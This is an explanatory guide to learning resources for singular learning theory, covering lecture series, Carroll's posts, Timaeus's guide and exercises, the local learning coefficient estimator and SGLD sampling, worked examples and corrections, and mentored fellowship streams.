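The format suits people who attend every week. Latecomers must catch up from recordings of live sessions, most over an hour long, with no fixed order to follow. There are no graded exercises, though a 35-minute recording called "working session 1" suggests that the group sometimes solved problems together. None of the first ten titles mentions running an experiment. Carroll's code or Suzuki's exercises can supply the missing practice. Students would benefit from starting one early, because thirteen sessions of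 theory give no practice in noticing when a sampler has failed.

For someone starting alone, sessions 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7 make a sensible first course of just over five hours, ending with the free energy. Sessions 12 and 13 add three hours on the main theorems and are best watched alongside chapter 6 of the 2009 book. The algebraic sessions, 4, 6, 8 and 9, can wait until the viewer has calculations to do for a particular model. Someone watching alone can't ask questions, so finding even one other person to watch with is worthwhile.

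## Concepts first: the 2023 summit lectures and Liam Carroll's written companion

Murfet's seminar took about a dozen sessions to reach the main theorems. A one-week summit in June 2023 was meant to explain the meaning of those theorems to people who might never prove them. Liam Carroll's five-post sequence, *Distilling Singular Learning Theory*, appeared the same month and covers much of the same material in writing.

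The case for teaching the concepts first is that the free energy formula is far easier to use than to prove. The volume law defines λ using only calculus, and a student who accepts the formula without proof can work out which of two regions will have more posterior probability. Alignment researchers also have to decide whether the theory deserves a year of study, and reading the proofs is a slow way to find out. In a comment on his posts, Carroll said they were meant to show the theory's key insights and signal that these might matter. Furman often found examples much easier to learn from than the general theorems. His *Singular Learning Theory* exercises assume that students have read Carroll's posts, watched the summit videos or studied something equivalent.

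### The summit

The Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit began with a week of online lectures, the Primer, from 19 to 23 June 2023, followed by an in-person week in Berkeley. Lin (2023) posted a notice with the Topos Institute, *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023*, inviting anyone to register for free. The institute streamed the lectures live. The notice gives 1 July as the last day, one day earlier than the original announcement did. It lists two venues for the second week, the Rose Garden Inn and Atlantis.

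The announced speakers included Murfet, Lin, the statistician Susan Wei, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel and Jesse Hoogland. The Primer required less background than the seminar, with a stated prerequisite of the equivalent of a technical undergraduate degree, such as one in computer science, mathematics or physics.

The second week was for research talks and collaboration. Its planned case study was the algebraic geometry behind a toy model of superposition, in which a small network stores more features than it has neurons. The organisers also planned a weekend hackathon to build new tools.

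The summit produced more than 20 hours of recordings. Later guides, video listings and viewers' notes identify several of them.

| Recording | Subject |
|---|---|
| SLT High 1: The Logic of Phase Transitions | How to reason about learning with the free energy formula |
| SLT High 3: The Learning Coefficient | Intuitions for λ |
| SLT Low 4 | Zeta functions and the free energy |
| Physics 3: Singularities and nonlinear dynamics | Probably catastrophe theory (80 minutes) |
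| Keynote by Sumio Watanabe | Phase transitions in learning (30 minutes) |
| The Plan | Probably the research agenda (22 minutes) |

The titles suggest a conceptual "High" track, a technical "Low" track and a physics track. The announced topics included thermodynamics, algebraic geometry and catastrophe theory, which studies how a system's equilibria appear, merge and vanish as conditions change smoothly. Other sessions covered experiments or introduced alignment and mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what trained networks compute. *Learn about SLT* still assigns High 1 to people who want to study how networks develop, and lists High 3 as optional.

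The Low track shows how an outline can omit a necessary argument. Leon Lang, a doctoral student at the University of Amsterdam, wrote a clear summary of Low 4, which follows the free energy through the state density to the zeta function. The summary starts from Z, the integral of exp(−nKₙ(w)) over the prior, and wrongly assumes that averaging Z over data sets replaces the sample estimate Kₙ with K. For a fixed w, exp(−nKₙ(w)) is the product of the ratios p(Xᵢ|w)/q(Xᵢ), and each ratio averages to 1 under the true distribution, as long as q is positive wherever p is. The average of Z is therefore 1 for every model, good or bad. Handling the randomness of the data requires the separate argument from the 2009 book.

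### A phase transition in numbers

The earlier example of a simple region and an accurate one comes from Furman's exercises, and it contains the main idea of the conceptual approach. The free energies are:

region 1: 0.3n + 20 log n

region 2: 0.5n + 2 log n

The coefficients of n are the best losses per observation in each region, and the coefficients of log n are the learning coefficients. Region 1 is more accurate, but it is as complex as a regular model with 40 parameters, while region 2 is only as complex as one with four. The posterior probability of a region is proportional to exp(−F), where F is its free energy, so a small difference in F is enough to make one region much more probable than the other.

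| n | Free energy, region 1 | Free energy, region 2 | Posterior share of region 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 122.1 | 59.2 | almost 100% |
| 550 | 291.2 | 287.6 | 97% |
| 571 | 298.2 | 298.2 | 51% |
| 590 | 304.6 | 307.8 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 438.2 | 513.8 | almost 0% |

At n = 550, region 2 fits the data worse by 0.2 × 550 = 110, but its complexity term is lower by 18 log 550, or about 114, so its free energy is still lower. The fit term grows in proportion to n and the complexity term only as log n, so region 1 must eventually have the lower free energy. The two are equal when n = 90 log n, at about n = 571, and most of the posterior moves from region 2 to region 1 within 40 observations.

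The posterior can stay in a region after another region has become better for prediction. With the same numbers, the expected loss on new data, which is roughly the growth rate of the free energy, is 0.3 + 20/n in region 1 and 0.5 + 2/n in region 2. Region 1 therefore predicts better from about n = 90, but the posterior stays in region 2 until n = 571. When it moves, the expected loss falls from about 0.50 to 0.34.

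The transition point depends mostly on the difference in loss. If that difference were 0.4 instead of 0.2, the posterior would move at about n = 248, and if it were 0.02, at about 8,100. The formula leaves out terms that stay bounded as n grows, so 571 is an estimate even if every coefficient is exact. An extra 5 in region 1's free energy, for example, would delay the transition by about 30 observations.

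Lang asked a deliberately naive question about such comparisons: why not choose one big region that contains every good parameter? That region has the lowest free energy, but the free energy of two merged regions is at most log 2, or about 0.69, below that of the better one. The comparison is informative only when the regions are separate and correspond to different kinds of solution.

### Carroll's five posts

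Carroll adapted the sequence from the 2021 thesis on phase transitions. The Long Term Future Fund gave a grant for the work, and Murfet supervised and edited it. *DSLT 0. Distilling Singular Learning Theory* says that readers need basic Bayesian statistics and multivariable calculus but no algebraic geometry, and it recommends reading Hoogland's shorter introduction first.

| Post | Date in June 2023 | What it delivers | What it only gestures at |
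|---|---|---|---|
| DSLT 0 | 16 | Outline and reading list | Relevance to alignment |
| DSLT 1 | 16 | λ as a volume exponent | Resolution of singularities |
| DSLT 2 | 18 | Free energy formula, with two small examples | The proof, and noise in the data |
| DSLT 3 | 20 | Which weights give the same function in a two-layer ReLU network | Deeper networks |
| DSLT 4 | 24 | Phases, and two sampling experiments | Changes over training time |

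LessWrong's *Singular Learning Theory* page lists estimated reading times of 17 minutes for DSLT 2 and 19 for DSLT 3, but checking the calculations will take much longer. Carroll had also planned a post on alignment, but a separate research agenda, developmental interpretability, took its place.

#### Effective dimension

Carroll's *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* (2023) starts with the simple case, where K is quadratic in some directions and flat in the others, and counting the quadratic directions gives the effective dimension. This count fails when the second derivatives of K are all zero at the minimum but K still rises in some directions. This happens at the origin in the earlier model with mean ab, where the count would be zero. Carroll therefore uses the volume of nearly optimal parameters instead, which works in both cases.

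This definition gives λ = 3/4 for Lin's x⁴ + y² without any rule for adding coefficients, because the nearly optimal points fill an area proportional to ε^(1/4) × ε^(1/2). The post also gives the rule for products of powers and says that Hironaka's theorem can bring any suitable K into that form. It doesn't work through a blow-up, and the zeta function appears only in an appendix. A reader who finishes the post can interpret λ and calculate it in simple cases, but will need Lin's thesis for harder ones.

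In comments, Lang pointed out a mistake in the formula for extracting λ from a ratio of volumes, and Carroll corrected it. Carroll's vocabulary still differs in that he uses "singular" for all the models that Watanabe's theory covers, including regular ones, and "strictly singular" for those that are not regular.

#### Accuracy against complexity

Carroll's *DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor* (2023) begins with ordinary model selection. Carroll fits polynomials to noisy points from a quadratic curve and compares their BIC scores. The quadratic has the lowest score, 62.80, against 63.09 for a straight line and 64.83 for a cubic. A polynomial of degree 15 has the lowest loss but a score of 87.22. (The scores imply 61 data points, and the last one counts 15 parameters instead of 16. The correct score is about 89.3, which doesn't change the ranking.) The statistician has to compare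 separate regular models this way because every parameter within one model has the same complexity. Complexity varies within a singular model, so its posterior already reflects this kind of comparison between regions of a single parameter space.

Carroll illustrates this with a single parameter w and a K that is zero at both w = −1 and w = 1, but flatter at 1. The function K = (w + 1)²(w − 1)⁴ has this shape, with λ = 1/2 at −1 and λ = 1/4 at 1. Under a uniform prior, the posterior puts about nine times as much probability near 1 as near −1 when n = 100, and about 29 times as much when n = 10,000. The ratio grows only as n^(1/4), so when two solutions are equally accurate, the preference for the simpler one can build up slowly, whereas a difference in accuracy produces a sudden switch like the one at n = 571.

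In Carroll's next example, the flatter minimum is slightly less accurate, and the posterior shifts away from it at about n = 17. The free energy formula is unreliable at such a small n. For the function above, at n = 17, the constants that the formula leaves out contribute 1.06 to the difference in free energy between the two minima, more than the 0.71 from the learning coefficients. Carroll avoids this problem by computing the integrals numerically, and warns that the examples replace the noisy Kₙ with K.

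Like Watanabe's books, the post leaves open how training relates to the posterior. Lang pointed out that in the one-parameter example, gradient descent would stay in whichever valley it started in, even after the posterior had moved to the other. Lang suggested that the Bayesian picture of training might hold only in high dimensions, which a one-parameter example can't test.

In the post, Carroll uses "WBIC" for the formula nL + λ log n, where L is the best loss, rather than for Watanabe's estimate from posterior samples. Carroll also mistakenly calls WAIC a measurable form of WBIC.

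#### Why regions differ in neural networks

DSLT 3 classifies all the ways in which a two-layer ReLU network can change its weights without changing its function, when the inputs range over the whole plane. Rescaling a hidden unit and swapping two units are always possible. Others depend on the function. For example,

ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(−x − 1) + 2 = ReLU(1 − x) + ReLU(x + 1)

for every x, although the units on the right are active on the opposite sides of their boundaries. Between −1 and 1, both units on the right are active and their slopes cancel.

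A symmetry that exists everywhere does little to concentrate the posterior in one region rather than another. In episode 31 of AXRP (2024), a podcast on AI risk research, Murfet says that the theory would be rather boring if it were only about such symmetries. It is interesting because some regions have different kinds of degeneracy, which arise from modelling the truth in qualitatively different ways. In Carroll's networks, these differences come mainly from redundant units, which can be switched off or can together do the work of a single unit.

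The post's simplest illustration of this doesn't quite work. The model is ReLU(w₁x) + ReLU(w₂x) and the truth is ReLU(x), so any non-negative weights that add up to 1 are correct. Carroll expects the learning coefficient λ to be lower at the ends of this line, where one unit is off, than in the middle. But near both the ends and the middle, the weights with loss within ε of the minimum include a strip whose width is proportional to √ε. The extra area beyond the ends is proportional only to ε, which is too small to change λ. So λ is 1/2 in both places, and the example shows redundancy but not a difference in complexity.

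DSLT 4 has a better example, a network with two inputs and two hidden units. The true network also has two hidden units, and Carroll gradually rotates their weights towards each other. At π/2 (about 1.57) radians, the weights coincide and one unit would be enough. At 1.26 radians, configurations with one unit switched off already have more posterior probability than those that use both, even though none of them can reproduce the truth exactly yet. The formula predicts this exchange of accuracy for simplicity.

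ReLU networks are not analytic, so Carroll can't use the learning coefficient directly and instead cites an upper bound by Watanabe, which counts the parameters of the smallest network that computes the function. The count is nine for two units and five for one, which gives complexity terms of at most 4.5 log n and 2.5 log n. Estimating the free energies was too difficult, so Carroll judged the phases by where samples from the posterior fell, averaging four runs of 20,000 samples for each true network. He acknowledges that the prior, a normal distribution centred on zero, may have favoured switched-off units. The result supports the theory's qualitative prediction but does not test its numbers.

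The other experiment uses three hidden units and concerns a phase in which all the units are active in the centre and their slopes cancel. The phase disappears when Carroll lengthens one of the true weight vectors to about twice its original length. Carroll classes this as a second-order transition because the phase vanishes without ever having been the most probable one under the posterior.

Lang also asked whether these transitions are related to grokking, in which a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. Plots of grokking often have a logarithmic time axis, so a change that looks sudden can take up most of the training run. Lang also noted that modern language models often see each piece of data only once, which brings the number of training steps closer to the number of observations. This makes training more like the setting the theory describes, though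 the two still differ. Researchers continue to explore such questions in small models. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) studies the free energy in toy settings relevant to interpretability.

### From the summit to Oxford

A University of Amsterdam workshop that September, *Machine Learning, Singularity Theory and Phase Transitions* (2023), used a similar order but kept more of the mathematics. Its programme gives the first day to background, including resolution of singularities and the zeta function. The main results come on the second day, without proofs, and estimating learning coefficients on the third. The last day, "the fine print", has a talk on calculating λ with algebraic geometry and group discussions of the proofs and assumptions. Suggested topics include whether relatively finite variance is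 realistic and what the theory implies for ReLU networks. This is a good compromise for a group that includes mathematicians, because nobody has to follow a proof before knowing what it is for, and there is still an afternoon to discuss the assumptions.

The follow-up to the summit was a conference at Wytham Abbey, Oxford, from 5 to 12 November 2023. In *Apply for the 2023 Developmental Interpretability Conference!*, Van Wingerden, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) highly recommended that participants review introductory material such as Carroll's posts, and also suggested several of the summit lectures. The conference drew on algebraic geometry, Bayesian statistics and physics, but participants did not have to master all three, and the programme was to review the basics.

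A reader of DSLT 0 who wanted lectures on alignment reported that the YouTube link to the recordings led to an error page. Carroll replied that the playlist had "splintered", and linked to the channel with the videos and to a separate explanation of how they fit together. That explanation is a good place for new viewers to start, since a title such as "SLT Low 4" doesn't show what to watch before it. A sensible plan is to read DSLT 1 and DSLT 2, watch High 1, and then work through the two-region exercise by hand before going on to neural networks.

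## Separate paths for theory and experiment: Timaeus's reading guide, exercises and notebooks

Carroll's posts explain what λ means, but reading them isn't enough to measure it in a trained network. Timaeus teaches measurement separately from the theory. At its launch in 2023, it planned to spend part of its time bringing mathematicians, physicists and biologists into alignment research through concrete projects. Its guide, *Learn about SLT*, has a theoretical path for people with that kind of background and an applied path for machine-learning practitioners.

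The argument for separate paths is that theorists and experimenters start with different knowledge. A geometer may never have trained a network. An engineer already knows how to compute gradients and needs little more than that to estimate a learning coefficient. If engineers had to learn resolution of singularities first, they could spend months on it before finding out whether the method helps with their problem.

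### The two paths

The theoretical path is for students with a background in mathematics (especially algebraic geometry), physics or statistical learning theory. They read Carroll's five posts, do Furman's exercises with pen and paper, and then read Watanabe's 2022 survey and his two textbooks.

The applied path assumes a background in machine learning. Its main text is *The Local Learning Coefficient*, in which Edmund Lau, Furman and colleagues introduced the coefficient's estimator. Students then read a plainer explanation by Jesse Hoogland and Stan van Wingerden, and Furman and Lau's follow-up test of the estimator's accuracy. Next, they work through the notebooks for devinterp, Timaeus's Python package, and read at least the summaries of several papers on how networks develop. Finally, they estimate the coefficient for their own models.

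The guide has a reference version and a guided version, which differ on how separate the paths are. The reference version sends practitioners straight to estimation, while the guided version advises them to start with the theoretical foundation if they haven't already. A sensible compromise is to read Carroll's posts on effective dimension and the free energy formula first, since the estimator comes directly from that formula.

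The guide's research readings were also out of date in February 2026. They stopped at 2024, while Timaeus's research list, *Developmental Interpretability*, continued into January 2026. The newer work includes susceptibilities, which measure how the posterior responds to a small change in the data, and Bayesian influence functions, which measure how the losses on different examples vary together. The current devinterp package computes both, so students who rely on the guide will find functions in the package that the readings don't explain.

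### The dialogue and the 2025 sequence

Both paths begin with a short dialogue that Olli Järviniemi wrote while still a novice in the theory. Järviniemi had come across the learning coefficient many times before hearing that it simply measures volume, and the dialogue is meant to help others learn this sooner. Readers need no algebraic geometry to follow it.

The dialogue's example of a phase transition is less helpful. With little data, the posterior for a single parameter w concentrates near w = 0, where the loss is about 0.01. With more data, it jumps towards w = 1, where the loss is almost zero. But the solution near 1 is also flatter, so the free energy formula would favour it from the start. The jump comes late only because the prior gives that region very little weight. Järviniemi admits the example is artificial. Furman's exercise with two regions better illustrates accuracy competing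 with complexity.

The guide also has readings on why the theory might matter for alignment. In the brief *SLT for AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) argues that developers use the same methods to align models as to make them more capable, and that the main difference is the training data. Two models can behave alike on that data and still differ in deployment if they have learned different algorithms.

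Hoogland proposes a chain of four kinds of structure. Patterns in the data determine the geometry of the loss, the geometry determines the stages of training, and the stages determine the algorithms in the final weights. If researchers could work backwards along this chain, they could choose data that produces the algorithms they want. The chain is a hypothesis, and Watanabe's theorems address only part of one link, how geometry affects a Bayesian posterior. Hoogland also writes that success would not guarantee safety.

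The post was meant to open a sequence, but in August 2026 *SLT for AI Safety* still listed three further parts, on interpretability, alignment and present-day safety, as "upcoming". The post therefore explains the motivation but doesn't teach any methods.

### From the free energy to an estimator

The local learning coefficient (LLC) describes the neighborhood of a parameter w*. Let L(w) be the average of −log p(x|w) over the true distribution, and let w* be a local minimum of L. In a small ball around w* where no parameter has a lower loss, the volume of parameters with loss within ε of L(w*) follows the usual volume law, whose exponent λ is the LLC. If the multiplicity is 1 and ε is small, specifying the remaining region takes about λ more bits each time ε is halved.

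One of Furman's exercises shows why the local learning coefficient is useful. The model is normal with mean μ(μ − 2)², and the true mean is 0. As in Carroll's one-parameter example, the two correct parameters have different coefficients, 1/2 at μ = 0 and 1/4 at μ = 2. The whole model's coefficient is 1/4, but if training ends at μ = 0, the local coefficient of 1/2 describes the trained model.

Nobody can measure these volumes directly for a network with millions of weights. The estimator uses the free energy instead. Let Lₙ(w) be the average loss on n observations, and raise the likelihood to a power β, called the inverse temperature:

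F(β) = −log ∫ exp(−nβLₙ(w)) φ(w) dw

Differentiating with respect to β gives F′(β) = E[nLₙ(w)], where E averages over the posterior with the modified likelihood. If the prior keeps w near w*, the free energy formula says that F(β) ≈ nβLₙ(w*) + λ log(nβ). The derivative of this is nLₙ(w*) + λ/β. Setting the two derivatives equal and solving for λ gives the estimator:

λ̂ = nβ (E[Lₙ(w)] − Lₙ(w*))

So the LLC is nβ times the average rise in loss when the weights move at random around w*. This derivation assumes that the free energy formula remains accurate after differentiation. At this level of approximation, any β works. Lau and colleagues use β = 1/log n, the value from WBIC.

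The choice of w* matters more once the data are random. In the ordinary normal model with true mean 0, a flat prior and sample average X̄, the estimator gives exactly 1/2 for every β if w* is X̄, the parameter that fits the sample best. If w* is the true parameter, it gives 1/2 − nβX̄²/2, which averages (1 − β)/2. That average is 0 at β = 1 and 0.45 at β = 1/log n with 10,000 observations. Lau and colleagues worried that using the same data to train the network and to estimate its LLC might distort the result, but they saw no ill effects, and in this example using the data twice removes the error.

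The estimator also ignores multiplicity. For the model with mean ab, a uniform prior on the square and no sampling noise, the true value is 1/2, but the estimator gives about 1/2 − 1/(log(nβ) + 1.27). This is 0.38 with n = 10,000 and β = 1/log n, and 0.29 with nβ = 30, so even a perfect sampler would return an estimate much too low.

### Sampling around the trained weights

To compute the estimate, a student carries out these steps:

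1. Train the network and call its weights w*.
2. Define a local posterior proportional to exp(−nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²). The term with γ pulls the weights back towards w*.
3. Draw a small batch of data. Change the weights by ε/2 times the sum of γ(w* − w) and −nβ times the gradient of the batch loss, then add normal noise with variance ε to each weight. This method is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, or SGLD. Here ε is the step size, not the tolerance in the volume law.
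4. Repeat step 3 thousands of times and discard the early part of the run.
5. Average the losses from the rest, subtract the loss at w*, and multiply by nβ.

Each sampling step costs about as much as a step of ordinary training, which makes the method practical for large networks.

Choosing the settings is the hard part. Suppose nβ = 30 and the true mean is 0, again without sampling noise. For normal models with means μ and μ³, a perfect sampler gives estimates of almost exactly 1/2 and 1/6 when γ = 0.01, but 0.115 and about 0.0002 when γ = 100. The larger γ keeps μ within roughly 0.1 of zero, where μ⁶ is tiny. It therefore lowers both estimates, but the singular model's far more, so even the comparison between the two becomes misleading.

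Too large a step size can also make a run diverge. In the μ³ model with nβ = 30, the gradient term moves μ towards zero by 45εμ⁵, where ε is the step size. If ε = 0.001, this move overshoots zero and lands further away only when |μ| is above 2.6, which practically never happens. If ε = 0.1, the threshold is 0.82, and noise soon carries |μ| past it, after which each step is larger than the last.

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) give a full set of working values for estimating the LLC. They ran eight independent chains of 4,000 steps and discarded the first 2,500 steps of each, with nβ = 30, ε = 0.00005, γ = 0.01 and batches of 1,024. Estimating the LLC throughout one training run took about an hour on a TPU. They chose the settings by trying a range of step sizes and temperatures and checking plots of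 the loss during sampling.

Their nβ is much smaller than the theory suggests, since β = 1/log n would make it about 1,086 with 10,000 observations. Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, explain that SGLD behaves better at other temperatures. But with nβ = 30, an estimate of 15 means that the sampled weights have an average loss 0.5 higher than the trained weights. The estimate describes the landscape at that distance from the minimum, which may look quite different from the landscape in the limit used by the definition.

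For this reason, comparing estimates made with the same settings is safer than relying on their absolute values. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum went with lower estimated LLCs and better test accuracy, even when the training losses were all close to zero. Nobody knows the true LLC of such a network, so the experiment can't confirm the estimated values, though it supports their ordering.

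### The devinterp notebooks

The guide recommends an introductory notebook as the first practical exercise. The 2024 version of the package also came with notebooks on diagnostics, calibration (choosing the settings) and grokking. In the notes to that version of *DevInterp*, van Wingerden, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) called LLC estimation "more of an art than a science" and warned users to expect "some time and pain". The documentation for Timaeus's *devinterp package* also describes a tool for plotting estimates across step sizes and temperatures. This is probably the most useful thing for a beginner to try, because it shows whether a result depends on one lucky setting.

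*DevInterp* (Snell, Wind and colleagues, 2026) describes version 2.0, whose quick-start script computes the LLC of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion parameters. A single function now runs the sampler and returns the average estimate, the estimate from each chain and the loss at every step. Beginners should look at all three, because the average means little if the chains disagree or the loss is still rising at the end. A negative estimate means that the sampler found weights with a lower loss than the trained ones, so training had not reached a local minimum.

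Version 2.0 replaces the old sampling functions and requires datasets of tokenised text. Code written for version 1 won't run unchanged, so students following an older notebook need to install version 1.2 or translate the calls. Small models that don't process text also take more work in version 2.0, because users have to supply the evaluation code. This is a disadvantage for learners, since small models are the ones with known answers.

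### Deep linear networks as a check

A deep linear network can compute only what a single weight matrix could, but it is a singular model, and mathematicians have worked out its learning coefficients exactly.

Students can calculate the two-layer values in another of Furman's exercises, which uses a 2005 formula by Miki Aoyagi and Watanabe. For two h × h matrices and a true map of rank r, it simplifies to

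λ = (h + r)(3h − r)/8

with 1/8 added if h + r is odd. For h = 6, the coefficient is 13.5 when the rank is 0, 17 when it is 3, and 18 when it is 6. Half the number of parameters would be 36. The value 17 is the one behind the excess loss that Watanabe predicted in his 2007 experiment.

Aoyagi published a formula for deeper networks in 2024. Lau and colleagues compared their estimates with it in networks of up to 100 million parameters and found close agreement. But the comparison was flawed because the formula gives the lowest LLC among all the correct weights. They generated their weights at random, and the LLC at a particular point can be higher than that minimum.

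Two 2 × 2 matrices whose product should be zero illustrate the difference. If each matrix has rank 1, the LLC is 3/2, the minimum. If one matrix is invertible and the other is zero, all four entries of the zero matrix affect the loss to second order, so the LLC is 2. Compared with the minimum, a correct estimate of 2 would seem a third too high.

Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, fixed this by constructing weights whose exact LLC they could calculate. They used networks of up to 100 million parameters for the most degenerate points, but only up to about 10,000 for more typical points, where the calculation is harder. They then compared five samplers.

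Each sampler could reach an average error near zero at some step size, but with plain SGLD, many runs diverged at the step sizes that gave accurate averages. Two variants that adapt the step for each weight, based on the optimisers RMSProp and Adam, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes. They also ranked networks in the right order more often, which matters most when researchers follow changes during training.

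Hitchcock and Hoogland recommend the RMSProp version partly because its failures are obvious. If the step size is too large, its estimates far exceed d/2, the highest possible value. The Adam version gets worse gradually, with no clear warning. They also tried the RMSProp version and plain SGLD on attention heads in a small language model, and the RMSProp version gave more consistent results. The true values are unknown there, so they couldn't check whether those results were accurate.

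Plain SGLD underestimated the LLC at the most degenerate points but was accurate at typical ones. The two adaptive samplers overestimated it at typical points. Either error could exaggerate a fall in the LLC as a network becomes more degenerate, so a student who sees such a fall should check its size with a second sampler.

There is still no proof that these samplers should work. Existing guarantees for SGLD apply only if the gradient doesn't grow too fast. In a deep linear network with N layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N, so the gradient grows too fast when there are two or more layers, as in the μ³ example. Hitchcock and Hoogland describe the samplers' success as an open theoretical problem. They also point out that deep linear networks may not have every kind of degeneracy found in other models.

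The code repository *lambda_hat*, by danmackinlay, instead compares estimators against slower, more reliable sampling methods on small nonlinear networks with up to about 100,000 parameters. This tests the sampler on more realistic models, but it can't reveal errors in the estimator's formula, such as the one from multiplicity, because the slower methods use the same formula.

### Furman's exercises

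Furman's *Singular Learning Theory* exercises are the main practice material for the theoretical path. There are 19, and Furman marks exercises 1, 2, 3, 6, 8 and 10 as essential.

| Exercises | Subject |
|---|---|
| 1–6 | Normal models written with different parameters |
| 7–8 | Linear regression and two-layer linear networks |
| 9 | The local learning coefficient |
| 10–13 | Random data, temperature, free energy and phase transitions |
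| 14–17 | Fisher information, Hessians and changes of variables |
| 18–19 | The estimator, and the effect of the prior |

The six essential exercises do not cover the LLC or its estimator. Someone on the applied path should add exercises 9, 11 and 18, which take a few pages of algebra. Exercise 5 is also necessary because exercise 6 uses its result.

In exercise 5, the mean of a normal model is a^k₁ b^k₂, with k₁ and k₂ positive whole numbers. If the true mean is 0, then K = a^(2k₁) b^(2k₂)/2. Let a and b be uniform between −1 and 1, and let δ = √(2ε). K is below ε when |a|^k₁ |b|^k₂ is below δ. Since −log|a| and −log|b| are independent exponential variables, the probability of this is

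V(ε) = (k₁ δ^(1/k₁) − k₂ δ^(1/k₂)) / (k₁ − k₂)

if k₁ and k₂ differ. For small δ, the term with the larger k dominates. Since δ is proportional to ε^(1/2), λ = 1/(2 max(k₁, k₂)) and m = 1. With k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 2, for example, V = 2√δ − δ and λ = 1/4.

If both exponents equal k, the formula becomes

V(ε) = δ^(1/k) (1 − (log δ)/k)

so λ = 1/(2k) and m = 2. The logarithm makes it hard to find λ numerically. For k = 1, reducing ε from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶ and comparing the two volumes gives an exponent of 0.42. Even between 10⁻¹² and 10⁻¹⁴, it is only 0.47. Students who try this on a computer should not conclude that their algebra is wrong.

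Exercise 10 may also mislead them. It involves checking the volume law by plotting log V(ε) against ε, but a power law gives a straight line only if the horizontal axis is log ε.

Exercise 15 is to prove that λ is at least r/2, where r is the rank of the Fisher information matrix at the true parameter. This lower bound complements Lin's upper bound but can be weak. In the μ³ model, r is 0, so the bound is only λ ≥ 0.

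### The exercise on Hessians

Exercise 16 compares the Fisher information matrix with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The first part is correct because, at a parameter that reproduces the true distribution, the Hessian of the average loss L equals the Fisher matrix. Gietelink Oldenziel states the same result in lecture slides, with the same condition.

The second part is to prove that the corresponding matrices for a finite sample are also equal, but they are not. In a normal model with mean μ and variance 1, the total loss is Σ(xᵢ − μ)²/2 plus a constant, and its second derivative, the Hessian, is exactly n. The empirical Fisher matrix is the sum of the squared first derivatives, Σ(xᵢ − μ)². At the true mean, this sum is random, with average n and standard deviation √(2n). For 100 observations, the Hessian is 100, and the empirical Fisher matrix typically differs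 from it by about 14.

The third part says that if the Fisher matrix is zero in some direction, both Hessians are zero in that direction too, even away from a minimum. Suppose the mean is μ² and the true mean is c > 0. The Fisher information is 4μ², which is zero at μ = 0. The average loss is (c − μ²)²/2 plus a constant, and its second derivative is

−2c + 6μ²

At μ = 0 this is −2c. The model can reproduce the truth at μ = √c, but μ = 0 is a local maximum of the loss.

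For finite samples, the claim can fail even at the true parameter. If c = 0, the true parameter is μ = 0, where the Fisher information and the second derivative of the expected loss are both zero. But the second derivative of the total loss on the sample is −2Σxᵢ there, which has a standard deviation of 20 with 100 observations.

Both errors have the same cause. In one dimension, the second derivative of −log p is (p′/p)² − p″/p. If x is drawn from p, the first term averages to the Fisher information and the second averages to zero, because p always integrates to 1. If the data come from another distribution, or there are only finitely many observations, the second term's average generally isn't zero. A commenter found a mistake in exercise 17, where the interval is now correct, but did not mention exercise 16.

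Restricting the third part to true parameters and to the Hessian of the average loss would correct it. This restriction matters in experiments because a network in training is usually not at a true parameter, so a zero eigenvalue of its Fisher matrix doesn't show that the loss is flat in that direction.

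## Research under a mentor: fellowship streams and the courses around them

A student can run Timaeus's notebooks from start to finish and still not know whether the estimates are meaningful, because a badly tuned sampler doesn't always fail visibly. An experienced researcher can often spot the problem from a plot of the loss. Fellowship programmes put students in regular contact with such researchers and let them begin research before they have learned much of the theory.

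Working on a project also helps a student see which parts of the theory to learn. Tracking how a language model changes during training requires the local learning coefficient and a working sampler, but may never require a blow-up. Proving that the sampler converges requires the mathematics of random processes far more than algebraic geometry. Preparing for both in advance could take years, and much of the reading would go unused. Mentors know which open questions are small enough to answer in three months, which is hard to learn from a book.

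Doctoral training works in much the same way, which is a point in favour of the approach. The success of individual fellows is weaker evidence, because the programmes choose strong applicants who might have done well anyway.

### Two MATS streams

MATS, a fellowship programme for new AI safety researchers, divides its fellows into streams, each with its own mentors. The main programme is 10 to 12 weeks of full-time research. Fellows can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and in recent cohorts about 80% of applicants received one. Jesse Hoogland was a new mentor in the Winter 2024 cohort, which had 63 fellows and 20 mentors. Research managers, also new that winter, checked in with fellows every week and sent structured reports to the mentors.

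Hoogland and Daniel Murfet have offered two streams on singular learning theory. The earlier one, *Developmental Interpretability*, aimed to detect phase transitions during training, in the hope of preventing dangerous capabilities and values from forming. Applicants spent 10 hours, and at most 16, on a small open problem and wrote up their progress. They could copy freely from the devinterp notebooks, and the mentors didn't expect them to solve the problem or even get very far. Knowledge of algebraic geometry or statistical physics was welcome but optional. The mentors gave priority to people with a software background who knew PyTorch and could run experiments on their own. Mentoring took place on Discord, where participants met weekly as a group with Murfet and talked one-to-one with Hoogland more often.

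The later stream began after Murfet left the University of Melbourne in early 2025 to direct research at Timaeus. MATS says its ideal candidates have a strong technical background in mathematics, physics, computer science or biology and are willing to run machine-learning experiments. A shallow familiarity with the theory helps, but the mentors don't require it. Applicants who pass the first round prepare by reading Timaeus's public guide.

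By default, the mentors look for publications as evidence of research ability. For empirical work they also want engineering experience, at least at the level of ARENA, a course that trains engineers for alignment research. For theoretical work they want research experience in a field such as mathematics, theoretical physics or theoretical computer science.

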